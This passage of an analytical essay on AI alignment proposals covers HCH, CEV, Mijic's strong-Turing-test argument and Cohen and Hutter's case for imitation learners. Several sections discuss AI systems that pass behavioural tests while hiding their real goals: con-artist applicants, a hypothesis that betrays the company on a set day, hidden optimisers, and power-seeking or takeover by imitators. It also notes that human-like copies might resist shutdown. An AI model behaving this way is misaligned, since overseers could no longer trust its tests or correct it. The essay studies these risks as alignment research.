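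### Two other idealised people

Christiano's 2012 formalisation of indirect normativity mathematically describes a simulated person in a virtual environment with enormous computing resources. She can think for as long as she needs before writing down a goal, and the AI's goal is whatever she would write. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI can reason about how it would probably turn out, much as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to compute. HCH requires less of the person. Each copy of Joan works for a short time on a question small enough for her, so nobody has to stay sane through a thousand years in a simulation.

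*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would agree. The idealised people in CEV are well informed by definition, whereas HCH is a procedure, and its defenders have to argue that it produces good judgement. But CEV's definition gives very little guidance on how to find out what the idealised people would want, while HCH at least specifies who asks whom and what they may ask.

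CEV also has to combine everybody's wishes. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* argues that aligning an AI with "all human values", as CEV might need, is intractable, based on a lower bound that holds even for agents with unlimited computing power, however they communicate. It argues that the number of values is a bigger obstacle in practice than the number of agents. Its most extreme example is a world in which every possible state of affairs needs its own agreement. The result is a stronger objection to a CEV that must settle every disagreement than to one that acts only where people already agree. HCH avoids the problem by asking one person, but this leaves open why everybody else should accept her answer.

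### Three ways to read HCH

Researchers have asked whether HCH is aligned, whether it is powerful and whether anyone would have the resources to run it, sometimes without noticing that these questions need different kinds of evidence. Adam Shimi, who studies the methods of alignment research, organised the discussion by distinguishing three ways to read HCH. He first ruled out reading it as a scientific explanation, because enlightened judgement is an ideal and nobody has examples of it to compare with the theory.

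One can read HCH as a *philosophical abstraction* that makes the vague idea of enlightened judgement precise. The evidence for it is then its simplicity and how well it fits people's intuitions in clear cases. For example, most people would say that an enlightened judgement considers a question from many sides and changes only if new information comes in. The equation J = Rᴶ captures the second requirement exactly. An abstraction can miss some intuitions and still be useful if it fits the ones that matter for its purpose. Here, the purpose is to specify what an aligned question-answerer should do.

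One can instead treat HCH as an *intermediate alignment scheme*, more concrete than CEV but still short of a design. Researchers then assume that the ideal is what they want and ask how closely a real system could approach it, and what that would require. Experiments with real people are useful evidence on this question. Because researchers start by assuming that HCH is aligned, it would be unfair to criticise such experiments for not showing it.

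Finally, HCH can serve as a *model of computation*, like a Turing machine, and here the evidence is proofs. Nobody can formally define Joan, so the proofs replace her with an algorithm, which can be any that runs in polynomial time. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Evan Hubinger argues that training towards weak HCH can reach every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. He lists strong HCH as reaching R, which contains every yes-or-no problem a computer can settle at all. These results show how much the tree multiplies the ability of whoever is in it, if that person follows the right program without error, but they are not evidence that Joan would follow it or use the extra power well.

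Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, also read HCH as a model of computation. He described it as a limited kind of *reflective oracle*. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it answers at random when necessary to avoid a contradiction. He then compared HCH with *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Logical induction guarantees that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited money from its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

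HCH has no such guarantee by default. One copy of Joan might give a conjecture a probability of 70% while another gives its negation 70%. If Joan bets at those odds, somebody can sell her a one-dollar ticket on each for 70 cents, collect $1.40 and pay out only $1, whichever is true. Demski suggested that HCH might gain some of the guarantees of logical induction if the human's deliberation eventually noticed and corrected every inconsistency that an efficient bettor could exploit. That would be an interesting theorem, but its main assumption would be about how people think, and only observing people could support it.

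### Would the ideal judge well?

HCH idealises a person's circumstances rather than the person. Nobody can bribe the simulated human or keep her up all night, and she can work in settings that a real human could not, such as a tree of a billion copies of herself. But she may be worse than the original, for example if she is an imperfect prediction of a real human or stays sane for only an hour after the simulation starts. She also starts afresh with each question, whereas the real person can sleep on a problem, take a course, or admit next month that she was wrong.

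The woman in the 2012 proposal is also in a position no one has ever been in, because her words will become the goal of a powerful machine. Commenters on Cohen's households worried about how people behave in extreme situations. Wei Dai calls human weaknesses of this kind *human safety problems*, by analogy with the failures of machine-learning systems. Sudden power might corrupt Joan, and an argument that nobody would think of in ordinary life might persuade her of something terrible. HCH reduces the danger of corruption, since most copies answer small questions and have little power. It might increase the danger from persuasion, because a tree that searches through huge numbers of arguments will tend to find the most persuasive ones, which need not be the soundest.

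Joan might also answer a question that nobody asked. Suppose the company asks HCH how to word a letter about late payment, and Joan cares a great deal about the good of the world. She has a billion assistants and perhaps only one chance to send out a message, so she could reasonably conclude that she should use it to describe a treatment for malaria. The better her values are, in the sense of wanting the best outcome for everybody, the stronger the temptation. This is awkward for HCH as a philosophical abstraction, because an enlightened judgement about a question should at least answer it. The company could choose somebody who conscientiously does what she is asked, but then the standard would be the judgement of a person who is obedient as well as wise, which could differ from that of a wise person in an emergency.

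Another difficulty is that every copy has the same blind spots. One of ten colleagues reviewing a contract may know about a recent change in the law, but if Joan hasn't heard about it, ten copies of her will all miss it. Her moods and turns of phrase could also spread from copy to copy. A gloomy question might produce gloomy sub-questions, whose gloomy answers might push the final answer in the same direction even though no copy did anything unusual. This is more plausible than a sentence that brainwashes everyone who reads it, because when a message departs slightly from the pattern, the next copy's natural reaction restores it. The effect is likely to be worst for philosophical and moral questions, where no calculation at the bottom of the tree corrects the drift.

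Christiano's own main doubt was whether people are clever enough. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than her first reaction, however many copies of herself she consulted, and a wiser being might say the same about us. Christiano replies that adults, unlike the child, know to ask how they should approach a question, and a few days gives them time to use the answer. He thinks there may be a threshold beyond which a person with enough help can eventually work out almost anything. The claim is convincing for chess, because an adult who can apply the rules reliably has all the ability she needs. It is mostly a hope for political economy, though Christiano adds that even without a threshold our considered judgement would probably be much wiser than we are.

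In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky considers a tree that works out an advanced method for training neural networks, although no individual in it understands the method. He does not see how the individuals' good intentions would carry over to the system that does understand it. More generally, he complains that Christiano's answers to one objection seem to make others worse, and that he knows of no single concrete setup in which everything works at once. Defenders answer that the individuals' good intentions only need to ensure that nobody is trying to sabotage the result, and that the rest of the safety would come from carefully planning in advance how the individuals should divide up and combine their work. The instructions to the copies would then matter as much as the choice of Joan, and nobody has yet written adequate instructions.

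The strongest defence of HCH applies to several of these worries. If human researchers can solve the alignment problem, a reliable imitation of them with more time and more copies should be able to solve it too. Real researchers might well make any reasoning error that the imitated ones would make. Anyone who rejects HCH because people reason badly therefore has to explain why they trust people to find something better.

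This is a good reply to general pessimism about human reasoning, but it works less well against complaints about the tree itself. Real researchers differ from one another, run experiments, and carry forward far more from one day to the next than they could put in a message. The designers could easily reduce some of these differences from the tree by imitating an entire research community rather than one person, and letting its members work for months instead of hours. But the arrangement would then look less like HCH and more like the large group of imitations that Cohen wanted, and it would be harder to learn. The reply also implies only that the imitations would do about as well as we would, which is little comfort if we are likely to fail.

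### Can people split problems up?

Everything so far relies on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the assumption that difficult questions can be divided into easier ones. Some questions clearly can be. A person choosing where to buy a house could assign one copy of herself to judge each feature of each neighbourhood in each city. With two hundred cities, thirty neighbourhoods per city and thirty features, she would need 180,000 copies, each with an easy job. Other copies could combine the reports and compare the neighbourhoods two at a time until only one was left.

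The letter about the bankrupt photocopier company is harder. Joan might ask one copy how much the customer owes under his lease and another copy who is entitled to the money. The second copy discovers that the company sold its leases to a bank last year, on terms that changed what customers owe. This makes the first copy's answer wrong, but neither copy can notice. If Joan had read all the papers herself, she would probably have seen the connection. To divide the question properly, she would have needed to know already that the two parts were related.

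In an experiment from around 2020, Ought tested whether people could judge arguments with little context. It showed each participant a single step of a short, structured argument for a claim about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Small errors also add up over longer arguments. People who judge each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every step of a ten-step argument right only about 60% of the time.

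The experiment is weak evidence against HCH because the participants were different people with little practice, whereas copies of Joan would share a vocabulary and could develop conventions over millions of questions. But it does show that good intentions and a sensible procedure are not enough, even on a task much easier than alignment research. Ought had already pointed out that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and that a mistake further down can have the same effect if the people above are careless. It suggested letting every piece of work be corrected later, instead of making it final once somebody sends an answer. That would help with slips that a fresh reader can see, but not with the bankruptcy letter unless somebody eventually read both halves together.

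John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that HCH would be a terrible way to organise copies of people, because real organisations show how badly people solve problems when they split them into pieces. He thinks a major difficulty is *credit assignment*, or working out which parts of a joint effort are responsible for its success or failure. If the photocopier company loses customers, for example, the cause might be its prices, its machines or Joan's letters, and each department's staff can see only their own part.

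Wei Dai replied that people in real organisations have a motive to claim credit and avoid blame, and that economists attribute most organisational inefficiency to such conflicts of interest. Copies of one person would share the same aims and have an almost unlimited supply of free labour, and he asked why that would not be enough. Wentworth answered that, in his experience, employees at start-ups of about twenty people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He added that some distortion is reflexive, since people tend to hide evidence against their own conclusions even when they gain nothing by it, and their copies would do the same.

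Another participant in the exchange described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted one another, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that each person could do as she liked and pay the house one dollar per *microcovid*, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. After that, they spent far less time negotiating. The price helped because each resident could see, in a single number, how much risk her plans would impose on the others. It was not needed to prevent cheating, since nobody had been cheating.

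Dai did not think such detailed, labour-intensive work was necessarily a problem for HCH, because its labour is free. Somebody else suggested that 90% or even 99% of the tree's effort could go into organising and checking the rest. Wentworth objected that copies would have to do this work too, and that designing a good organisation is about as hard as the alignment problem. He seems right that more labour does not help until somebody knows how to use it. Dai is right, however, that experience with companies does not show how much of their trouble would remain among people with identical aims. The start-ups and the shared house suggest that a fair amount would, but those groups had about twenty people or fewer, and HCH might need a billion.

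## The argument that an AI passing a strong Turing test is aligned

HCH needs copies of one person to work together in a way that nobody has tried. A simpler plan is to copy everybody and keep the institutions people already have. Roko Mijic, a member of the AI safety community since 2008, described this plan in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 December 2024. He presents the post as a proof that aligned superintelligence is possible, assuming that machines can pass a very demanding Turing test.

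A machine passes the ordinary Turing test if a human interrogator cannot identify it after a few minutes of conversation. Others had already connected this test with alignment. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) calls a machine behaviourally aligned if it behaves indistinguishably from a human, and treats value alignment as the part of behavioural alignment that concerns moral behaviour. It credits the idea to Allen, Varner and Zinser, who proposed a Moral Turing Test in 2000. Mijic's test needs a much better judge than the ordinary one, because he thinks language models have already passed the ordinary test and he wants to draw a conclusion about the fate of the world.

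### Replacing people one at a time

Mijic's test uses a *detector*, which can be any combination of people and machines that performs at most 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in total. The detector compares two collections. One consists of many copies of a human H, each living through about a year from a different ordinary starting point (sleepy, slightly tipsy, distracted). The other is a similar collection of copies of a machine, m(H). The machine passes if no detector can find a statistical difference between the two collections from their outputs. The *strong Turing test assumption* is that such a machine exists for every human.

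He then defines alignment in two ways. In the first, an AI is aligned if it makes each outcome as likely as it would be if the present system of human government continued. The second uses a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. An AI is aligned with U if it makes each score as likely as the best possible human team would, where the team has at most ten billion members and roughly the Earth's present resources.

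The proof for the first definition goes as follows:

1. For every person, there is a machine that no permitted detector can tell from that person.
2. Suppose such a machine replaces one person, such as the President of the United States. If this made a detectable difference to what happens in the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that tells the machine from the President.
3. The rest of the world is a permitted detector.
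4. So replacing the President makes no detectable difference to what happens.
5. The same reasoning covers the next person, and the next, until machines have replaced everybody with any formal or informal control over the world.
6. An AI is aligned if it gives the same probabilities of outcomes as human government would.

Therefore the whole collection of machines is an aligned AI. Mijic needs the third premise but does not state it separately. The proof for the second definition is the same, except that it starts from the best team for U and replaces its members.

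On a smaller scale, the photocopier company could replace its managing director, then Joan's manager, then Joan. If it began to lose more customers once the machine was answering Joan's mail, her customers and colleagues would together have detected the machine. Nobody has to lose a job, since Mijic says it would be enough to give the machines the inputs that people would have received and carry out the machines' decisions, for example through robotic soldiers and police.

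The fifth step has a gap because differences too small to detect can add up. If each replacement can change the probability of a war by up to ε without detection, n replacements can change it by up to nε. With ε at one in a million, replacing a thousand officials changes the probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but replacing eight billion people could change it by any amount. Cryptographers use the same kind of step-by-step replacement, which they call a hybrid argument, and they have to keep track of this sum. Mijic could close the gap by assuming that the machines match people exactly, but then the proof would not need the detector or its limit.

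### A detector the size of the world

The second premise explains why the detector must be so powerful. What matters about a President may be one decision in a crisis, whose effects appear only after other people have reacted to it for months. A judge who chats with the machine for five minutes will learn nothing about this. Only a detector that includes those other people and follows events for long enough is guaranteed to register every difference that matters.

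Mijic's limit probably does not allow such a detector. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a rough guess, eight billion brains perform about 2.5 × 10³² operations a year. That is 250 times the limit, not counting any computers. Mijic posted another copy of the argument with a limit of 10³⁵, which would cover about 400 years of everybody's thinking, but that is still not many years for a statistical comparison. With 200 years under the real President and 200 under the machine, the detector could just about detect a rise in the yearly chance of a crisis from 50% to 60%, but not a much smaller change.

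Mijic admits that simulating the world to find out whether an AI can emulate Einstein is overkill. He says a local interface around each person would work roughly as well, although it would make the proof much less clean. The product formula for Joan's correspondence is a good reason to agree with him, because it guarantees the right consequences if the machine's outputs have the right probabilities in every situation. A local test also takes much less computation. On the same guess about brains, 10³⁰ operations would be enough for about 30 million years of one person's thinking.

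However, the local tester has to decide which situations to try. Joan's replacement would receive the letters that really arrive, including angry ones provoked by its own earlier mistakes, while a tester at the mailbox has to think of these in advance. The tester should at least be free to write to the machine and see how it answers. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) compared interrogators in a Turing test with judges, both people and language models, who only read the transcripts. The judges were less accurate than the interrogators, and overall did worse than chance.

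The human half of the comparison is even harder to build, because there is only one Joan and she lives through each year once. Testers cannot collect a thousand versions of her year in which she starts out sleepy in some and tipsy in others. Anyone who could produce them would already have a faithful simulation of Joan and would not need the test. Real testers can compare the machine only with the record of what she did, which will reveal differences in her habits long before it reveals differences in things she does once a decade.

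Mijic replies that nobody has to run the test. He assumes that sufficiently accurate copies exist, and says building and validating them may follow "some different and more practical path". This makes the first premise easier to defend, because it now concerns only which machines are possible. He argues that the brain is a computer shaped by evolution, that it must correct most of its own noise to think coherently for long, and that the function it computes can run equally well on other hardware. He finds it rather mystical to deny this.

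One commenter put the chance of an AI passing the strong test below 1%, at least without a superintelligence to build it, because there are so many possible detectors and the copy has to fool them all. Another granted that an indistinguishable imitation might be possible, but said that nobody is close to making one, or even to knowing how they would find out. The second position seems better. If thinking is computation, a program that matches Joan very probably exists among all possible programs, but knowing this would barely help the photocopier company find it.

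### Government by copies of people

Under Mijic's first definition, an aligned AI is exactly as good as the government people would have had without it. If that government had a 10% chance of blundering into a nuclear war this century, the AI would have the same chance. One commenter objected that this moves the alignment problem into human organisations, where it remains unsolved. Dictators hold on to power and refuse correction, officials chase targets that no longer measure anything useful, and states build pyramids and commit genocide. Mijic answered that people would at least get an outcome equal to the one they would have had without AI, and that he knew of no other proposed system with that property.

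This is a fair reply to people who fear that AI will make things much worse, but it fits less well with Mijic's view of a future without AI. Shapira (2025), in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, summarises Mijic's position before the two debate. Mijic holds that alignment is easy and that the fighting over superintelligence poses a high existential risk in the near term, but that humanity's course without AI poses an even higher one. An AI aligned by his first definition would faithfully reproduce that course.

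The practical version might not even reproduce the old government's outcomes. In the proof, a machine takes the President's place and the rest of the world carries on as before. In the practical version, the real President is still alive, and several hundred million citizens have found out that copies are governing them with the help of robotic police. If the first premise is true, the copies would respond to the resulting protests as the people they imitate would. But those protests would not have happened under the old government, so the outcomes would not have the same probabilities.

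Under the second definition, we need not settle for the present government, and this is the definition that is meant to yield a superintelligence. Mijic lets the best possible team include any human who could naturally have existed. He concedes that even this team might not be very good, but points out that anyone campaigning to stop AI would also limit the future to human teams, probably much worse ones.

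That is a reasonable defence of the team's abilities, but the definition has two other problems. Nobody could train or test copies of people who never lived, because no records of them exist. The definition also allows any U, including the number of complaints closed, which staff can raise by closing complaints unread. A perfect copy of the best team for that score would be aligned with U in Mijic's sense, but customers would be no better off. The second definition therefore again requires someone to write down what good service is, which imitation had avoided.

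Mijic regards the choice of team as a political and ethical problem, separate from the technical problem of making accurate copies. He wants to use people's long experience of organising other people into working institutions. A commenter who had once suggested scanning one good person and making him a virtual king saw Mijic's proposal as a more general form of that idea. Mijic did not think the person had to be good. The commenter replied that a single king would have to be, but that with many copies, the system organising them would have to be good instead. Mijic agreed about the king, but called a single ruler a very unusual arrangement.

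In a December 2025 talk on how human-like safe AI needs to be, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said that making anybody, human or not, an arbitrarily powerful dictator of the universe is a dicey game. He also noted that humans do not let others shut them down and do not like being brainwashed, so an accurate copy of a person would lack some of the safety properties that developers want. Copying a whole society addresses the concern about dictators better than copying a king does, because the copies can check one another as people do, but it does not help operators who want a system they can switch off.

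### The con artists who apply for the job

Most of the comments concern a different problem. One commenter, whom another identifies as jimrandomh, argued that an AI smarter than a human would realise it was being tested, do what the testers wanted, and pursue its real goal later. An AI with any goal could reason this way. The commenter also said that nobody can build a test environment that a clever agent would mistake for the real world if the agent could explore it freely for a long time.

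The exchange then turned to a comparison with hiring bank tellers. A bank tests applicants for trustworthiness and advertises the job at a local college and on a private forum for brilliant con artists. The con artists will pose as ordinary students until they have access to the money, so the test is almost irrelevant, and the bank would do better not to attract them. Similarly, if developers use very powerful training methods and then try to cut the result down to an imitation of one person, they cannot use a Turing test to determine whether they have succeeded or whether the system is hiding its strength.

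The bank learns little from the test. Suppose half the applicants are con artists, and 90% of honest applicants pass. If 90% of con artists also pass, half of those hired will be con artists, the same as with no test. If the con artists have practised and 99% of them pass, they will make up 52% of those hired. Something similar can happen with real judges. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, people reading transcripts were more likely to call the best version of GPT-4 human than to call the actual people human.

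A finite test can also miss a machine that is not hiding anything. Suppose that Joan's assistant departs from her behaviour in one situation in a million, at random, and that the company tries it on 10,000 situations. It passes with probability

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

If it then answers a thousand letters a day, it has about a 31% chance of departing from Joan's behaviour at least once in the first year. To have a 95% chance of catching such an assistant beforehand, the company would need to test it in about three million situations. Joan would have to supply her own answers for comparison, which would take her 300 years at forty letters a day and 250 working days a year.

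Even three million clean trials would be reassuring only if the trials resembled the letters that arrive later. If the assistant goes wrong only when the company is bankrupt, and no test letter mentions bankruptcy, the calculation does not apply. It also does not apply to a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. More computing power will not help the detector here, because policies that behave identically in every test situation produce the same evidence.

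*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) develops this point into a theorem about behavioural tests and gives an example built on Llama-3, one of Meta's language models. Such a test identifies a class of policies that comply under the test's conditions, but it cannot verify that any of them would comply under all conditions. The tests still measure how well a system complies in the area they cover, so the paper does not conclude that they are useless. But a company that has tested its assistant on ordinary mail should claim only that the assistant handles ordinary mail.

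Mijic first replied that a machine fails the test if it ever stops acting like the human, whether or not anybody is looking. This exasperated the other commenter, because the point of a test is that people can do it before it matters. If a teller passes the bank's test and later runs off with the money, the sensible conclusion is that the test did not work. Mijic answered that his test is a mathematical criterion, like the centre of mass of a building, rather than something people carry out. A given AI either meets it or does not.

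Mijic can define the criterion this way, but it then differs from the one in his post, which covers about a year of life from run-of-the-mill starting conditions. A system that waited thirteen months before stealing the customer list would meet the post's criterion, so meeting it does not establish his conclusion about the future of the world. Extending the criterion to all circumstances forever would support that conclusion, apart from the difficulties about small differences and displaced presidents, but no finite set of observations can show that a machine meets the extended criterion.

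The commenter also complained that the argument now amounts to saying that aligned AI is aligned AI. Mijic denied this, because a human might also kill you if given the chance, and a machine that passes the test must be equally likely to do so. He is right that matching a human and being safe are different properties. The historical record of what millions of humans do when they live together links the two, and he gives this as the reason the criterion is useful.

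### How the machine came to pass

Mijic's best reply is that if developers look for the smallest model that mimics a person, its smallness will rule out exotic behaviour such as waiting for a chance to betray them. This argument has some merit, because a program that contained a complete model of Joan and also a plan to rob the company would be longer than the model of Joan alone. If the plan took twenty extra bits, a learner that halved a program's weight for every extra bit would give the model of Joan alone about a million times as much weight.

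But a con artist works out what a student would say as he needs it, from general knowledge of people, without keeping a complete model of a student in his head. A program that did the same might be shorter than a detailed model of Joan. Besides, developers adjust a large network until its predictions are good rather than searching for the shortest program. Mijic himself says they would have to make sure the model did not have too many parameters.

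Mijic expects developers to start from an AI that is already slightly superhuman. They would use it to generate carefully controlled training data, and add a much larger and more thorough set of human ratings than they use now. He thinks this would be by far the easiest of three tasks. The other two are solving the usual problems of human politics and stopping anyone else from building an opaque superintelligence. A commenter replied that all three are hard and that failing at any of them would be catastrophic. Mijic's proposal also raises the con artist problem again, because the data would come from a system more capable than a person, and developers would first need some reason to trust that system.

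Two further objections were that the machines might generalise badly to unfamiliar situations, and that machines that were perfect substitutes individually might behave unexpectedly in large numbers, as a sandpile can collapse when one more grain is added. Mijic replied, correctly for exact copies, that a machine that computes the same function as the brain will give the same outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and that piles of the same sand will collapse equally often.

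Copies with a small fault are less reassuring, because machines made by one process could all have the same fault. If two clerks each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is one in a trillion. But if the same news story triggers the fault in every machine, the chance that the whole staff fails together is one in a million. In a test that replaces one clerk at a time, only one machine can fail, so the test would not reveal this joint failure.

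Carlsmith describes conditions under which testing a mind reveals a good deal about it. He imagines a brain emulation that its operators get to know very well before using it in a high-stakes situation. They should not give it an intelligence-enhancing drug when they deploy it, since they would then be deploying a mind they had never tested. For AI systems, he adds that scheming has to be eliminated by some other method first, because a schemer deliberately misleads anyone trying to predict its behaviour. Scheming is less of a worry with an emulation, because it is made by copying a brain rather than by searching for anything that gives the right answers. If Joan does not cheat her employer, her emulation probably won't either, and a test would mainly have to find errors in the scan.

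## Whether a close but imperfect imitator could be dangerous

Any real imitator of Joan will make some mistakes about her, and the danger depends on the kind of mistake. The photocopier company can tolerate an assistant that occasionally misjudges a late payment. Some researchers fear a worse problem, in which training produces a *hidden optimiser* (a "mesa-optimiser" in the literature), a goal-pursuing process inside the model that nobody specified. Such a process might answer Joan's mail perfectly for years because doing so served its own goal. Cohen and Hutter argue that this is very unlikely to end in human extinction. Whether they are right matters because they want regulators to restrict AI systems that plan over the long term, without putting the same burden on imitation learners.

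### What people would do with total control

Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that took total control over humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of any human, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would let humanity die out. Their argument assumes that an advanced imitator imitates humans well. They add that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should justify every step leading to it.

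No human has ever had total control. In the 2024 forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's draft, Matthew Barnett objected that this is only because nobody has been able to get it, so there are no data on what people would do if they could. Similarly, Joan has never stolen from the company's bank account, but she has never had access to it. A faithful imitator would do whatever Joan would do with the password, and her old mail doesn't show what that is. If 300 people had held total control and none had let humanity die out, a statistician could be 95% confident that fewer than one person in a hundred would, but nobody has held it, so the statistician can't set any limit.

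Vasco Grilo, who had posted the draft, replied that few people would seek such power. He argued that somebody who receives ten million dollars will usually invest it safely rather than gamble for ten trillion, because more money would add little to her happiness, and that a good imitator would be equally cautious. People also gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it overnight would not be behaving like a person. Barnett agreed about the caution but said that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted the ten trillion without other people's broad consent, if they could keep and spend it. That figure is a guess, but his distinction between what people want and what they can do is sound, because the argument depends on people's wishes and the historical record is evidence of their abilities.

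Cohen and Hutter's argument is much stronger against extinction than against tyranny. Grilo pointed out that extinction would kill the ruler's family and friends and leave nobody to praise her. Barnett was also fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want extinction, though he called this an extrapolation. His own reason for thinking imitators safe was that imitation probably won't give them godlike powers, and he warned against relying on their weakness in the long run. Even if both are right about extinction, that doesn't rule out an imitator that ruled everybody and kept them alive.

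Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, called the argument naive because some people want everyone, or at least most people, dead, and somebody could imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups could not afford the most powerful models, and that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to cause it. He expected the leading models to keep imitating ordinary people and to stay ahead of anything a terrorist could train. Safety then depends partly on how many imitators there are. Suppose one person in a million would cause extinction if given the power. A single all-powerful imitator of a randomly chosen person would be fairly reassuring. But if a million people could each run an imitator of themselves capable of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63%.

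The most disputed premise is that an advanced imitator imitates well. Cohen and Hutter collected six arguments that such an imitator could fail catastrophically, none of them peer reviewed, and tried to answer each. In most of the arguments, something inside the imitator behaves like a human until it has a reason to stop.

### A hypothesis that waits

The Bayesian learner from the first section, which weights its hypotheses about Joan by how well they predicted her replies, shows why this behaviour is hard to rule out. Let H be the true description of Joan. Let D be the hypothesis "act like Joan until day T, then send the customer list to a rival". The learner starts by giving a hypothesis that takes n bits to write down a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. Suppose D is k bits longer than H. For any data from before day T,

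weight of D / weight of H = 2⁻ᵏ × P(data | D) / P(data | H) = 2⁻ᵏ

because both hypotheses gave every reply the same probability. Fifty years of Joan's mail would leave this ratio exactly where five years left it. An ordinary inaccurate hypothesis fares much worse. If it gave each of Joan's replies 10% less probability than H did, its weight relative to H would fall by a factor of more than 10⁴⁵ over a thousand replies.

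Only the k extra bits lower D's weight relative to H's. If k is 10, D has about a thousandth of H's weight, and an assistant that draws its replies from the weighted mixture has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the list on day T. If k is 20, the chance is about one in a million.

D also has a version for each possible day of betrayal. Suppose the idea of betraying the company takes 20 bits to specify, and picking one of 4,096 days (about eleven years) takes another 12. Each version then has k = 32 and a weight of about one four-billionth of H's. But the 4,096 versions together have 2¹² × 2⁻³² = 2⁻²⁰ of H's weight, so the chance of a betrayal at some point in the eleven years is about one in a million. That chance depends only on the 20 bits for the idea, because adding up the versions cancels the 12 bits for the date.

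This protection can be strong, and Cohen and colleagues proved a formal bound on such events for an imitator that can ask Joan for help. But the protection depends on the hypotheses that wait being longer than the truth. If one were shorter, the learner would rank it above the truth from the start, and no amount of ordinary mail would change that.

### Whether the truth is the simplest explanation

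In 2016, Christiano gave a reason to think that such a hypothesis might be short. Cohen and Hutter restate it as the Cartesian Demon Argument, named after the demon that Descartes imagined feeding him false experiences. A good predictor considers many complete models of the world that fit its data. In some of these models, intelligent beings outside our world broadcast the data, hoping that a predictor is simulating them. They pick their broadcasts at random, and occasionally one matches a record of human behaviour on Earth. The predictor comes to rely on the model that contains this broadcast, and the beings then send a well-timed "mistake" that leads people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests. "Intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is a short description, so a learner that favours short descriptions should give it significant weight. Christiano thinks the argument is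 possibly correct for the AI that people will build.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner could leave the beings out. The beings are supposed to choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A learner could simply suppose that its data come from such a world:

- With the beings: the beings and their scheme + which world + where in it the data come from
- Without them: what counts as an important, exploitable world + which world + where in it the data come from

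The two hypotheses differ only in their opening terms. Cohen and Hutter think the one with the beings takes much longer to describe, because it must also specify their scheme, which intelligent beings need not attempt. The scheme would use a lot of resources, the beings could never check whether it had worked, and the reward is extremely abstract. If the scheme added 50 bits, the hypothesis with the beings would have about 10⁻¹⁵ of the weight of the one without. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simplest explanation, we should believe in them ourselves.

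Cohen and Hutter also correct what they consider a mistake in Christiano's original argument. He argued that a complete explanation has to specify where in the world the data come from, that this takes many bits, and that the beings might reduce that number. But beings who pick a place at random are no more likely to pick the right one, so both descriptions need those bits. Christiano did not object when Cohen made this point in 2021, although Cohen and Hutter say that later conversations left his view unclear.

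The rest of the dispute is about two program lengths that nobody has measured. A defender of Christiano could say that clever beings would work out which worlds are exploitable, so a description of their universe need not define "exploitable". Cohen and Hutter could answer that the learner must still specify a universe that contains such beings and where in it to look for their broadcasts. Their side seems more plausible, but this is a judgement about the shortest programs in some programming language, and intuitions about those are unreliable.

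Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gave a less exotic reason for worry. People plan, so a flexible learner that favours simple models should learn something close to human planning, but probably not an exact copy. A person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or care only up to a point about how much she achieves. The learner might leave out these limits and produce a planner that looks ahead indefinitely and tries to achieve as much as possible. Power could well be useful to such a planner for almost any goal. Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered. He noted that small mistakes might be harmless and that designers could choose models that are bad at planning.

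Cohen and Hutter restate this as the claim that "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so a learner might pick it up from cases where people do X very well. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a model that acted like a human in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would need a longer description than one that acted like a human throughout. They also argue that "optimal" is ambiguous. People who work hard on something, such as the wording of a paper, may look optimal in the everyday sense, but they don't take over the world first to help them write it, as a strictly optimal planner might.

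This is a good answer when the wrong planner behaves differently from Joan in ordinary mail. Suppose a planner without her limits takes 30 fewer bits to describe, so it starts with about a billion times as much weight as the correct one. Suppose also that the two differ on one letter in a thousand, and that on each of those letters the wrong planner gives Joan's actual reply half the probability that the correct one does. At forty letters each working day, five years of mail come to about 50,000 letters, so the planners differ on about fifty. The wrong planner then loses a factor of 2⁵⁰ relative to the correct one, which more than cancels its initial advantage of 2³⁰.

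If the two planners differ only when there is a chance to gain enormous power, the mail contains no letters on which they differ, and the head start remains. Krueger's example could be such a case. In later remarks, he explains more fully that he worries about superhuman planning because most reasonable measures of simplicity would rate it simpler than human planning. If he is right, the reply about unwieldy exceptions is weaker, because a single planner without limits might explain both the ordinary mail and the takeover.

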